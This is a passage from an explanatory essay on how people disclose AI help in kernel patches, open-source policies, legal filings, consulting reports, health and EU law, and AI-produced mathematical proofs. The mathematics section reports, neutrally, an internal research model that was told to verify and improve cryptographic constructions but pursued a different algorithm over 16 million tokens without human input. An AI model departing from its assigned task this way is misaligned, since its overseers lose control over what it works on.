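Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, had doubted from the start that a tag was needed. He thought a note in the commit message would do. In the October discussion, the developer Laurent Pinchart argued that the project should state clear expectations about AI even if some people ignored them. Torvalds replied by attacking rules against using particular tools. He cared that developers understood their work, and he suggested sarcastically that the project should also ban compilers,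 the programs that translate code into machine instructions, so that developers could prove they did.

Comparing a model to a compiler works as an argument against a ban, but when used against disclosure it resembles River's comparison with a typewriter and leaves out the fact that a model, unlike a compiler, chooses how to solve the problem. Torvalds has not hidden his own use of AI. *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel*, in Tom's Hardware, reports one example.

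The maintainers agreed that they still wanted contributors to say how they had made a patch, but in the cover letter. *Corporate Linux* (2026), from the blog LPAR, objects that nobody will later be able to tell whether AI-generated code caused a defect. It also warns that the project may have more trouble enforcing its license if it can't show which parts people wrote.

The old tags would have helped only a little with either problem, because most commits had none and a tag didn't identify particular lines. They could at least have been used to study some trends. In September, Torvalds joked that AI was to blame for an unusually large test release, and Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, noted that the tag offered a proper way to find out. But with so many tags missing, a count would have given only a minimum for the number of AI-assisted commits.

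### What other projects require

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, examined 1,000 of the most popular active projects on GitHub and found 118 with a policy on AI contributions. Of those, 92 allowed AI help and 26 discouraged it. Among the 118 policies, 88 required a human in the loop, 60 required disclosure, and four explicitly made disclosure optional. The disclosure count may be slightly high because it includes Electron, a toolkit for building desktop programs, which only encourages disclosure.

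| Approach | Project | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Gentoo, a version of Linux | No AI-generated contributions |
| Prior approval | NetBSD, an operating system | Core developers must approve AI-generated code in writing |
| Conditional acceptance | Ghostty, a program for typing commands | Contributors disclose all AI use and can explain their code without AI tools |
| No disclosure rule | ClickHouse, a database | Contributors may mention AI but don't have to, because it is an ordinary tool |

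Hora and Robbes found no AI policy for the other 882 projects, so most popular projects may still let individual maintainers decide how to handle AI-assisted contributions.

"Human in the loop" also covers different demands. Storybook, a tool for designing web pages, requires a person behind every pull request. Ghostty requires that person to understand all of the code. The survey respondent who had reviewed a model's output but felt "I wasn't in charge" might meet Storybook's requirement but not Ghostty's. Disclosure rules can be just as vague. Some projects require disclosure only for "significant" or "meaningful" AI help.

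Robles and German combined these 118 policies with another developer's list, for a total of 209 projects. They had Claude classify the policies and then checked every case by hand. They counted 42 projects that prohibited AI contributions and 34 that regulated them, and looked for the reasons each project gave.

| Reason | Projects that prohibit AI (42) | Projects that regulate AI (34) |
|---|---|---|
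| Contributors must understand their code | Not a separate category | 34 |
| Code quality | 33 | 34 |
| Work for maintainers | 34 | 30 |
| Copyright and licensing | 24 | 9 |
| Trust and conversation between people | 15 | 14 |
| Contributors' learning | 14 | 12 |

All 34 projects that regulate AI-assisted contributions gave contributors' understanding of their changes as a reason for their rules. This is the same demand as Mirończuk's authorial warrant, but the projects reached it for practical purposes. If a contributor can't explain a change, a maintainer has to work it out and may have to repair it for years. Some experiments with programmers have measured understanding, but none of these policies does, so reviewers have to judge it from the contributor's answers.

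The line between prohibiting and regulating AI isn't sharp. Robles and German quote Ghostty among the projects that prohibit AI, but the policy that Hora and Robbes reproduce accepts it under strict conditions. Eight of the 42 projects that prohibit AI also had ethical objections, such as the energy that models use or the treatment of the workers who label training data. Contributors couldn't resolve these objections by checking their work.

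Some policies also depend on who is contributing. Ghostty and four other projects let trusted maintainers use AI at their discretion. LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, forbids AI on tasks reserved for beginners, because those tasks exist to teach people the code. Zig, a programming language, bans AI contributions from everyone. Its developers see reviewing a newcomer's first patch as an investment in a future colleague, which they lose if a model did the work.

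### Why some projects want the words to come from a person

Several projects accept AI-written code but not AI-written explanations. Jellyfin, a program for streaming films and music at home, forbids model output in pull request descriptions, comments and forum posts. NumPy and SciPy, widely used libraries for scientific computing, accept AI-written code if contributors disclose it, but not AI-written bug reports.

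This makes sense because maintainers can run code and test it, even though code, unlike a description, can crash a computer. They have no such test for a report that a program fails on certain files. An invented bug looks just like a real one until someone spends an afternoon trying to reproduce it. The commenter who compared a number that anyone can check with veterans' accounts of abuse made a similar distinction.

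Descriptions and replies also help a reviewer find out whether the contributor understands the change. If a reviewer asks why a function ignores empty files, a contributor who made that decision can explain why. But a contributor who pastes the question into a model can return a fluent answer without having thought about it, and the reviewer will have spent that time questioning the model instead of the contributor.

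A contributor can still get an explanation from a model and retype it. The rule at least makes them read and write the answer, but it can't guarantee that they understand it. The rule can also make contributing harder for people who don't write English well. The kernel's guidelines are more flexible here because they let a model write or translate the commit message if the contributor discloses it.

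### Why reviewers want more evidence

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries. Each answered the same questions about pull requests written by people and pull requests written largely by an AI system. 64.9% rated their trust before review lower for the AI-written ones, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving them.

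| Respondents who | Person's pull request | AI-written pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Would block approval if doubts remained | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would accept their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would pause a review because ownership was unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Reviewers normally learn a lot from knowing who wrote a change, such as whether the author has worked on that part of the program before, tests carefully and answers questions. This information is much less useful when a model wrote the change. In that case, respondents cared more about the expertise of the person who instructed the model and whether the change was small enough to check.

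They also relied less on tests. Suppose a shop's software should round discounts down, but a model misreads the instruction and writes code that rounds them up. If the same model writes the tests, they may check for the same wrong amount and pass. A reviewer can catch the error by working through an example by hand, and more respondents said they would rely on this method.

A reviewer can ask someone who wrote code what it was meant to do, but a person who submits an AI-written change may not know why it rounds a number up, for example, or whether anyone intended it to. Rahman and colleagues describe this as a problem of "evidence-ownership": reviewers need someone who can support the claims behind the change and maintain it afterward.

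These figures are self-reported, and experiments have produced mixed results. Singh and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, showed 385 developers code revisions labeled as human or AI work and found that the labels had no clear effect on whether developers accepted the revisions. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. In another experiment, with 28 participants, those who knew that a model had written the code checked some things more thoroughly. The Microsoft experiment described earlier found almost no penalty for disclosure, but its reviewers judged code that an engineer had submitted with AI help, not code from an AI system working largely alone.

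### Labels inside companies

Companies, including the AI laboratories where models write most of the code, publish little about how they label code in their private repositories. Their public projects have different rules. Microsoft asks people who contribute to TypeScript, its programming language, to disclose AI use. Meta's Docusaurus, a tool for building websites, asks for disclosure when AI wrote a significant part of the code, and expects contributors to be able to explain every line. Block, a payments company, tells contributors to its AI agent Goose that they needn't mention AI, since it would be odd not to have used it. These policies are for outside contributors, though, and a company may want different information from its own staff.

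Some coding tools add a label by default. GitHub Copilot and Claude Code can automatically record their use in pull requests or commit messages, according to *Developers and Generative AI* (Tufano, Pepe and colleagues, 2026). In data from January 2025, the researchers found 32,651 likely traces of Copilot on GitHub and classified 30,356 of them (93%) from standard phrases. In 21,933 pull requests, the phrase showed that Copilot had written the description, but not who had written the code.

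An automatic label appears even when a contributor would forget to disclose AI help or be afraid to, so it avoids two of the problems that the kernel had. But it may appear on a change that a developer rewrote completely, and developers can delete it. If it uses the "Co-authored-by" line, which normally credits people, it suggests that the model shares authorship. The maintainers of attrs, a Python library, forbid listing AI systems in that line and require contributors to own the copyright to every line they submit.

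When a model helps with nearly every change, the label doesn't show reviewers which changes need extra attention. They need more specific information, such as whether a person chose the design, which tests ran and whether anyone read the code. Ryabitsev's proposed tag would provide some of this. Rahman and colleagues recommend that review tools separate model-generated claims from what a person has verified, and show which doubts remain.

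A label with the model's version could still be useful after the merge. If a company discovers that one version often mishandles dates, it can search for changes made with that version and check them again. This works better inside a company than in the kernel project, because an employer can choose its developers' tools and set them to record the version automatically.

Such a record doesn't replace review. Rahman and colleagues cite studies of public repositories which found that many pull requests from AI agents received no human review, and that people often guided the agents without independently inspecting the code. A company can require an engineer to approve every change, but if models produce changes faster than engineers can read them, engineers may approve code they haven't read.

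## What do courts, clients and regulators require?

Lawyers, consultants and doctors owe courts, clients and patients more than colleagues owe one another, but most of the extra duties concern checking the work. Courts increasingly require lawyers to verify what they file, and only some also ask whether a model helped. Laws in the European Union and California require disclosure of some AI-generated text, but both exempt text that an accountable person has reviewed.

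### Why clients are owed more than colleagues

An engineer who doubts a colleague's code can read it and run it, but a patient usually can't tell whether an explanation of a blood test is right, and may not find out even after following the advice. Economists call such services credence goods, because buyers have to take their quality on trust. Mistakes can also do more harm to a client, who can lose a house because of bad legal advice, than to a colleague, who may lose an afternoon to a poor memo.

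Judges can more easily check what they receive, since they can look up any case a lawyer cites. But they couldn't get through their caseload if they had to check that every citation was real. The other side also has to pay its lawyers to search for decisions that may not exist.

Clients often pay for a particular person's judgment too. Bird and Hills argued that a person's duty to have their own reasons depends on what they have agreed to provide. A company that asks a tax lawyer whether a merger is safe has paid for that lawyer's opinion, but it probably doesn't care who filled in the standard forms.

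### The lawyers who cited cases that didn't exist

The best-known failure of this kind occurred in Roberto Mata's injury lawsuit against the airline Avianca. In March 2023, his lawyers filed a brief in a New York federal court that relied on decisions invented by ChatGPT, such as *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had got the cases from ChatGPT. He wasn't admitted to practice in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca didn't check the cases before signing.

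Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find the decisions that Mata's lawyers had cited. Judge Kevin Castel ordered copies, and Mata's lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, he fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Castel wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper about using a reliable artificial intelligence tool for assistance." The lawyers had breached Rule 11 of the federal court rules, under which anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the law supports their arguments. They made matters worse by standing by the cases after the court had questioned them. Disclosing the use of ChatGPT might have led Avianca's lawyers to search sooner, but it would not have met the signing lawyers' duty to check.

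LoDuca's role shows the risk of signing for someone else's research. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a similar case from 2026, in which a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief with invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

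Other penalties have been much heavier. A New York federal judge ended a case as a sanction and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered his false citations (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). Ending a case can also punish a client who could not have known the citations were false. In Florida, an appeals court found at least 46 invented items in one lawyer's filings (Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*).

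### Should lawyers have to tell the court?

Weeks before Castel's decision, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas began requiring lawyers to file a certificate stating either that no generative AI had drafted any part of their filing or that a person would check whatever it drafted against a traditional legal source. Other judges issued their own orders, and some asked lawyers to name the tool.

Supporters of such orders think that having to sign a statement makes lawyers check before they file. The other side also knows to look closely when it sees a statement, and a lawyer who signs a false one has committed an offense that is easy to prove.

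Critics argue that lawyers already have to verify their filings, so a separate rule for AI adds little but paperwork. Such a rule can also be hard to apply now that ordinary legal search tools contain models, and lawyers who appear before several judges have to track different orders. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed a certificate on AI use in November 2023 and dropped it in June 2024. It reminded lawyers that "'I used AI' will not be an excuse" for misconduct.

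By late 2026, several courts had chosen to write new rules about verification:

- The federal appeals court for Colorado and five other states requires a person to review every filing that uses AI, a step that Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, calls unprecedented.
- In Florida, filers must certify that what they cite exists and is accurate, according to LaGrone (2026), in *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse*.
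- Connecticut's judges require filers to verify independently any citations, legal authorities and evidence that AI produced, and threaten to end the cases of those who don't (Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*).
- New York's courts tell lawyers that they don't have to disclose AI use but must verify every citation and keep a record of having done so, as The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026) summarizes their guide.

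Because Florida requires filers to vouch for their citations, a court that finds an invented case doesn't need to establish whether a model was involved. The Linux kernel's tag failed because that was hard to establish. The Florida and Connecticut rules also apply to people who represent themselves. These people may depend most on a chatbot, and many lack both the training and the paid databases that lawyers use to check its output.

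Some courts still require lawyers to disclose AI use. In October 2026, the Superior Court of Cherokee County, near Atlanta, began requiring a disclaimer on AI-assisted motions. According to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers when tools used in court* (2026), the judges acted after AI-drafted motions appeared in a murder case and the Georgia Supreme Court banned an assistant district attorney.

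A federal judge barred lawyers from relying on AI for real-time answers in her court after she caught one using a chatbot to answer her questions during a hearing (Davis, 2026, *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*). A lawyer in a hearing has no time to verify an answer. Judges also ask questions partly to test a lawyer's argument, and reading out a model's reply doesn't help them do that, even if the lawyer discloses its source.

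### What lawyers have to tell their clients

Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024 by the American Bar Association, the largest organization of American lawyers, advises lawyers on the association's model rules of conduct. It isn't binding, because each state sets its own rules. The opinion doesn't require lawyers to tell clients about every use of AI, but it identifies situations in which they must.

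| Situation | What the lawyer should do |
|---|---|
| The client asks whether the lawyer used AI | Answer truthfully |
| The client's contract or guidelines require disclosure | Disclose it |
| The lawyer wants to enter the client's information into a tool that learns from what users type | Get the client's informed consent first |
| The output will influence an important decision, such as an estimate of who will win | Consult the client |
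| AI use affects the fee or whether it is reasonable | Explain this to the client |
| Anything else | Decide from the circumstances |

The third situation concerns confidential information entered into the tool. Correcting the draft can't undo that disclosure, so the opinion requires the client's consent beforehand. A standard sentence in the contract is not enough, and the lawyer needs to explain the risks to the client.

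Fees raise a separate problem because many lawyers bill by the hour. In the opinion's example, a lawyer spends 15 minutes giving a model the information for a court document. The lawyer may charge for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the document would once have taken to write. A client may therefore learn something about the lawyer's use of AI just from the hours on an honest bill.

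State bars have since written longer guidance. In October 2026, the New York State Bar Association approved its 96-page *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which cover verification in one guideline and communication, disclosure and consent in another. This separation is sensible because a lawyer can meet either duty without meeting the other.

### What Deloitte told its client

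In the Deloitte Australia refund case mentioned at the start, the client had approved one use of AI, but the errors came from other uses that Deloitte hadn't disclosed.

In December 2024, the Australian government's employment department hired Deloitte to review the system that automates penalties for people on welfare. In a letter released by the Department of Finance, Deloitte says it first gave the employment department a proposal describing the AI tools it might use, their risks and the safeguards. The employment department agreed to a ChatGPT-based system for analyzing computer code, which ran in the department's own cloud account.

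Just before finishing the report, the Deloitte team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's in-house AI platform, to shorten a court case summary and to complete the citations and format them to match a style guide. Deloitte called these "publishing related tasks." They resemble what Mirończuk calls routine delegation, but *completing* a citation means supplying facts, and the tools supplied false ones.

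Emails and letters released by the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations list the errors in the report. It cited two books by the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford that don't exist, one of them on several pages. It misspelled a federal judge's name and attributed to her two sentences she never wrote, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs. In three places, the reference for her decision led to an unrelated migration case.

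Deloitte's staff had reviewed the AI output, correcting some errors and missing others. The client had also looked at the footnotes, and three days before the final report it sent Deloitte a list of broken links and missing page numbers, but the list did not mention invented sources. Few clients have a reader who knows the subject as well as Chris Rudge, the academic who exposed them. He noticed because he knew Crawford's field and had never heard of the book (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*).

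When a journalist asked about the sources in August 2025, Deloitte told its client, the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, the journalist asked about the false quotation. On September 2, Deloitte wrote to the finance department that AI had led to the faulty citations and that it had told its client the cause. The employment department replied that it had never heard this. Deloitte had told it only about "poorly transcribed" references, according to a letter in the employment department's second release of documents. HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* describes a "false assurance" followed by a quiet correction.

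In the same letter, the department demanded the return of the final payment of A$97,587.11. Its reasons were that the report fell short of professional standards and that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. CFO Dive reports that the firm refunded more than A$97,000, roughly 22% of its fee.

The corrected report disclosed AI use, but Deloitte said it had added a note on the code-analysis system, which the client had approved months before. Deloitte's list of changes included no such note on the tools that had produced the false citations. Anyone who read only the new disclosure could have wrongly blamed the code-analysis system for those citations.

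Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. The department worried that the errors still undermined them by giving readers less reason to trust the rest of the report. In its apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed." The department replaced the report again in February 2026 because of further corrections, according to the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

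### What Australia changed afterward

In December 2025, officials told senators that they were reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved government suppliers (Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025)). Under the government's new rules for buying advice, agencies decide whether consultants may use AI on a job, and those allowed to use it must describe their planned use when they quote a price (Australian Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026)). According to the guide, a ban could make the work slower and more expensive.

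Declaring AI use with the quote gives clients a chance to object before work begins. Deloitte had also described its plans, but the trouble came from something the team decided to do at the end. The declaration would therefore need updating whenever the plan changes, even for tasks that seem clerical.

The government's plan also included contract terms that make consultants fully responsible for their work "regardless of whether generative AI is used", the Oberon Review reports. Finance department staff must disclose AI use that significantly influences decisions, according to Digital Watch's *Australian Finance Department releases internal AI guidance*.

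### Freelancers and clients who misread each other

Freelancers rarely have a contract as detailed as Deloitte's, so they often guess what a client wants to know. For *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Angel Hsing-Chi Hwang and colleagues interviewed 41 freelancers and surveyed another 100, then asked 145 clients similar questions.

Nearly two-thirds of the freelancers (63.5%) believed that clients could usually recognize AI use from the work. Clients were much less sure, rating their confidence at 3.11 on a five-point scale. Some freelancers treat a client's silence as permission, but a client who hasn't noticed the AI hasn't agreed to its use. One freelancer assumed that clients can tell, and that if they don't mention AI, "that's a silent 'yes'."

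| | Freelancers | Clients |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is unnecessary | 53.8% | 40.7% |
| Freelancers should disclose without being asked (clients), or would do so (freelancers) | 8.6% | 25.9% |
| Clients allow AI use | 65.6% | 78.1% |

More clients think disclosure is unnecessary than expect freelancers to disclose AI use unprompted. But a freelancer who discloses it only when asked will disappoint about one client in four. The last row suggests that freelancers sometimes stay silent needlessly, since clients allow AI more often than freelancers think.

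Most of the freelancers who stayed silent about using AI found it awkward to bring up something so ordinary, much as an employee wouldn't discuss email software with a manager. They weren't afraid of how clients would react. Others had weighed the risks and thought that few clients strongly objected to AI, and that the time it saved was worth an occasional canceled contract or refund.

The researchers showed clients' written AI policies to 100 other freelancers, who often misread them, especially those that allowed AI for "minor" or "major" tasks. Freelancers considered drafting an email minor, but clients considered it major if the email went to a customer. When a policy banned AI, clients expected anyone who broke the ban to say so, but freelancers often concluded that they should keep quiet because disclosure would only prove they had broken it. Freelancers who had worked under explicit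 policies before read new ones more accurately.

These samples from freelance platforms were small, and the clients answered in general, not about work they had just paid for. Still, the confusion over "minor" tasks suggests that clients should say which tasks they allow AI for, such as proofreading but not emails to customers.

### Two laws that accept review instead of disclosure

The European Union's AI Act and a California health law, AB 3030, both require disclosure of certain AI-generated text unless a person's review of the text meets the law's conditions.

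| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California's AB 3030 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2025 |
| Text covered | Published text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest | Messages from clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices about a patient's clinical information |
| Usual duty | Disclose that AI generated or altered the text | State that AI generated the message, and explain how to reach a person |
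| Exception | A person has reviewed the text or it has gone through editorial control, and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility | A licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message |

The European rule covers a news site's article on an election but not a consultant's private report to a client or an email between colleagues. Breaking it can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, but it didn't propose changing the date for published text. The only Article 50 duty it proposed delaying was a separate one, which requires developers of existing AI systems to mark their output so that software can recognize it.

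California's law doesn't cover administrative messages, such as appointment reminders and bills. The notice must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and stay visible throughout an online chat. The instructions for reaching a person make this notice more useful than most, because a worried patient can contact someone about the advice.

### What review can replace

Both exceptions support the view that a competent person who takes responsibility for a text needn't disclose a model's help. They also give people a reason to check the text. If readers think less of labeled work, a publisher or clinic that wants to avoid the label has to pay someone to review the text first.

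How much protection this gives depends on the review. California requires a qualified reviewer, but its law doesn't specify how carefully they must read. Article 50 doesn't require the reviewer to know the subject, and a company can hold editorial responsibility. A report like Deloitte's might well have qualified for the exception, since staff had reviewed it and a firm answered for it, even though it quoted words that a judge never wrote. Under the first draft of a voluntary European code, from December 2025, publishers using the exception would record who was responsible and when they approved the text. Such a record helps identify whom to blame, but someone can sign it after a quick glance.

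If an article contains AI text but has no label, the public also can't tell whether an editor checked it. Only an inspection or a complaint is likely to reveal that.

The laws also treat a label as an alternative to review. A site that labels every article meets this part of Article 50 even if nobody reviews them, although other laws, such as those on defamation, still apply. Courts don't let lawyers choose between the two, so a lawyer in Cherokee County who adds the disclaimer to a motion must still check that the cited cases exist. The courts' approach is safer for people who can't check the work themselves, because a label gives a patient reason to doubt a message but no way to verify it.

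Even a careful review doesn't protect every interest of a client or patient. It comes too late to keep information confidential, and it doesn't make an inflated bill fair. Under California's exception, if two doctors each approved a draft from the same model and gave a patient the same advice, neither would have to tell the patient that a model had drafted it.

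## How should people present results that a model mostly produced?

In 2026, models began to supply the main ideas for important results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, while people checked the proofs, rewrote them and put their names on the papers. Many of them wrote openly about what the model had done. Mathematicians still disagree about whether someone who didn't have the idea counts as an author, and about how much AI companies should reveal when they announce results from models that nobody outside the company can use.

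### What a proof should provide

Mathematicians expect a proof to make its conclusion certain and to help people understand why it is true. They also expect particular authors to take credit for discovering a result and responsibility for its correctness. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, sets out these values.

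Even in school mathematics, a proof can provide certainty without much understanding. For example, the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n* squared, so 1 + 3 + 5 is 3 squared, or 9. A computer can check an algebraic proof of this line by line, but many people see why it is true only when they lay out tiles. Adding three tiles in an L shape to a single tile makes a two-by-two square, and adding five more makes a three-by-three square.

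Proof assistants such as Lean do this line-by-line checking for research mathematics. A person or a model writes the theorem and every step of its proof as code, and a small core program checks that each step follows from accepted rules and earlier results. Someone still has to make sure that the code states the intended theorem. If the code's definition of prime numbers included 1, for example, Lean could confirm a valid proof of a different theorem.

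On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds of results from an internal model. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems even a slightly better approximate answer is very hard to compute. The proof came with a Lean certificate, but the next day the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that almost nobody seemed to understand any of the released proofs yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof of the conjecture for years, found much of the model's version unclear.

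In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a central claim in the study of prime numbers. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean code is 17.4 million lines long. Reading it at one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would take more than eight years. Nobody has to read the code to accept the theorem, but a mathematician who wants to use the proof's ideas on another problem needs a far shorter explanation. The code also doesn't establish who deserves credit, since Lean would accept it whether a person or a model had the idea.

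### Two papers that explain who did what

In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster way to find a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest network that connects a set of points, such as towns that need cable. For decades, researchers had looked for a method that uses no randomness and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. In a statement that Aaronson quotes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Khanna, Putterman and Song said the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's 6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention." They then carefully verified the work before simplifying and clarifying it.

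A reader can infer that these researchers deserve credit for the presentation but not for the central idea. Simplifying the proof is good evidence that they understand it, because people can rarely shorten an argument without knowing which parts are necessary. But a model can simplify a proof too, and the quoted words don't rule out further help. The quote also doesn't describe the verification, so a reader has to trust the researchers that the proof is correct or check it.

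Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) give a fuller account of the model's role in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. Their October paper disproved two assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems, including finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. On the first page, they credit Claude with discovering the algorithm and describe their own work as understanding, simplifying, strengthening and extending it.

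At the end of the paper, they explain how this happened. An Anthropic employee was using an internal research model to study open problems in cryptography. The model's task was to verify and improve some existing constructions, but it developed the new algorithm instead. The session produced 16 million tokens (words or fragments of words) with no human input. In September, Anthropic shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams under a confidentiality agreement and offered them compensation.

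The two researchers also separate what they received from what they added. The central algorithm is essentially the one Anthropic sent, with a different presentation and numerical settings. They replaced the argument applying it to the two famous problems with arguments that experts already knew, and derived a version that answers individual queries quickly. In a footnote, they add that they had previously tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed. The algorithm that worked adapts one that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, so some of the credit belongs to older human work.

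This account gives readers more evidence that the results are reliable. After Alman and Vassilevska Williams finished writing, Anthropic used an internal model to check the main results in Lean. Lean's core program does the checking, so it matters little that the same company's models found the algorithm and wrote the Lean code. But the paper's list of checked theorems doesn't include the query version or the results for real numbers, so readers still rely on the written proofs for those. The new results are also stronger evidence of understanding than a simplified proof, since the researchers had to see what else the algorithm could do.

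### Two accounts of the same discovery

A hypergraph is a network in which one link can join three or more points. The hyperclique hypothesis held that no method for finding fully linked groups in such a network could be much faster than trying every group. Two papers disproved it in the fall of 2026, and their disclosures are very different.

*The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) lists Fischer as its only author, and its abstract ends by stating that the result is "almost entirely due to AI." The result came from a long chat with ChatGPT, and Claude then refined it, both with minimal human input. Both models also helped write the paper, for which Fischer takes full responsibility. *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (2026) reports that its authors suggested that ChatGPT use an algebraic approach, and that it obtained the main result "with a little encouragement." The paper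 links to the full chat and states that AI wrote none of the text.

| Paper | Credit | Reliability | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna, Putterman and Song | Main ideas from the model, presentation from the researchers | They report careful verification | They simplified the proof |
| Alman and Vassilevska Williams | Algorithm from the model, extensions from the researchers | Their own work, plus a Lean check of the main results | They simplified the algorithm and derived new results from it |
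| Fischer | Almost all of it from models | He takes responsibility but doesn't describe a check | His disclosure doesn't address it |
| *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* | Approach from the researchers, main result from the model | Readers can inspect the chat as well as the proof | They wrote all of the text themselves |

The gaps in Fischer's disclosure don't show that he failed to check or understand the proof. Colleagues may trust him because he is a specialist whose earlier work Alman and Vassilevska Williams cite. But a reader who doesn't know his name can't tell from the disclosure whether he worked through the proof or only trusts the models.

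The published chat is the best evidence of who deserves credit, because readers can see how much the researchers' suggestion contributed. Without such a record, common phrases can hide who did what. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) says the researchers developed the main ideas "through discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra." That could mean they had the ideas and the model raised objections, or the reverse. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) discloses help with "some proofs" without identifying them, although the researchers published Lean files that readers can check.

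More exact statements can still be short. *Space-Optimal Spanning Tree Algorithms in Bounded-Deletion Streams* (2026) lists which model helped with which section and appendix. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) reports that AI tools affected every section and that Claude proposed ideas, derived proofs and wrote the Lean code. It credits the author with an idea named in the text, earlier work from 2020, and checking both the proofs and the Lean statements. Checking the Lean statements is especially worth mentioning because Lean can't do that step itself.

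### What the Leiden Declaration asks for

The declaration grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025. A working group of 16 people, mostly mathematicians and computer scientists, published it on June 2, 2026, and more than 4,400 people have signed it. It has recommendations for individual mathematicians, professional organizations, governments and AI companies.

Individuals should include in their papers a section on the tools and computing resources they used. The section covers proof assistants and other mathematical software as well as language models, so it doesn't single out AI. The working group leaves its exact form open. Stating the amount of computing helps readers judge whether a university group could have obtained the same result.

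If a model helps with a published proof, the human authors are still solely responsible for its correctness and for citing all the relevant earlier work. The working group adds that credit also belongs to people, not to automated systems.

Finally, authors should try to find and credit the earlier work behind a model's output, because models often leave it out. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, for example, trace the new algorithm back to Coppersmith. Authors who can't trace an idea satisfactorily should say so in the paper. Tracing ideas requires knowing the field well, and people who rely on a model because they lack that knowledge may not notice what is missing.

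The working group also suggests that professional organizations require people to describe the central arguments of machine-made proofs, and require formal checking where appropriate. This treats understanding and certainty as separate goals.

Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of computer-checked mathematics, called the declaration "a well-thought-through response," according to The Next Web. In *The Leiden Declaration*, the mathematician David Bachman agreed with most of the declaration's values but thought its recommendations did more to protect the culture of mathematics than to protect those values.

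Bachman's main example was credit. Mathematicians usually cite the results they use directly, but not the results behind those. If a model's theorem builds on one person's theorem, later papers may cite only the model's. As models produce more of the recent results, people's contributions will be cited less and less, even if every author follows the rules. Bachman thought faster progress might be worth this loss. The declaration leans the other way and asks mathematicians to consider whether its values are worth a delay.

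Bachman also complained that the declaration doesn't address proofs that no person can follow. He imagined a 10-billion-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis and asked whether mathematicians should reject it even if a computer had checked it. He wrote this in June, five months before the 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Requiring people to describe the central arguments is a partial answer, but it assumes that someone can describe them.

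The rule on credit is also hard to apply to the papers from October and November. If a model generated the main ideas with almost no human help, and only people can receive credit, it isn't clear which people should get it. The working group points to "the collective human labor behind a result", which fairly describes how models learn mathematics, but a paper can't list everyone who contributed to that labor.

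### Does polishing a proof make someone an author?

Vladimir Lazić (2026), in *Where I Stand on AI*, objects to papers whose authors describe them as "AI generated, human verified." As he describes the typical process, someone asks several AI agents to prove a conjecture, often without being an expert in the methods the agents use. Another agent translates the draft into Lean code, and yet another writes the paper. The person then polishes the text, adds some references and signs it as the author.

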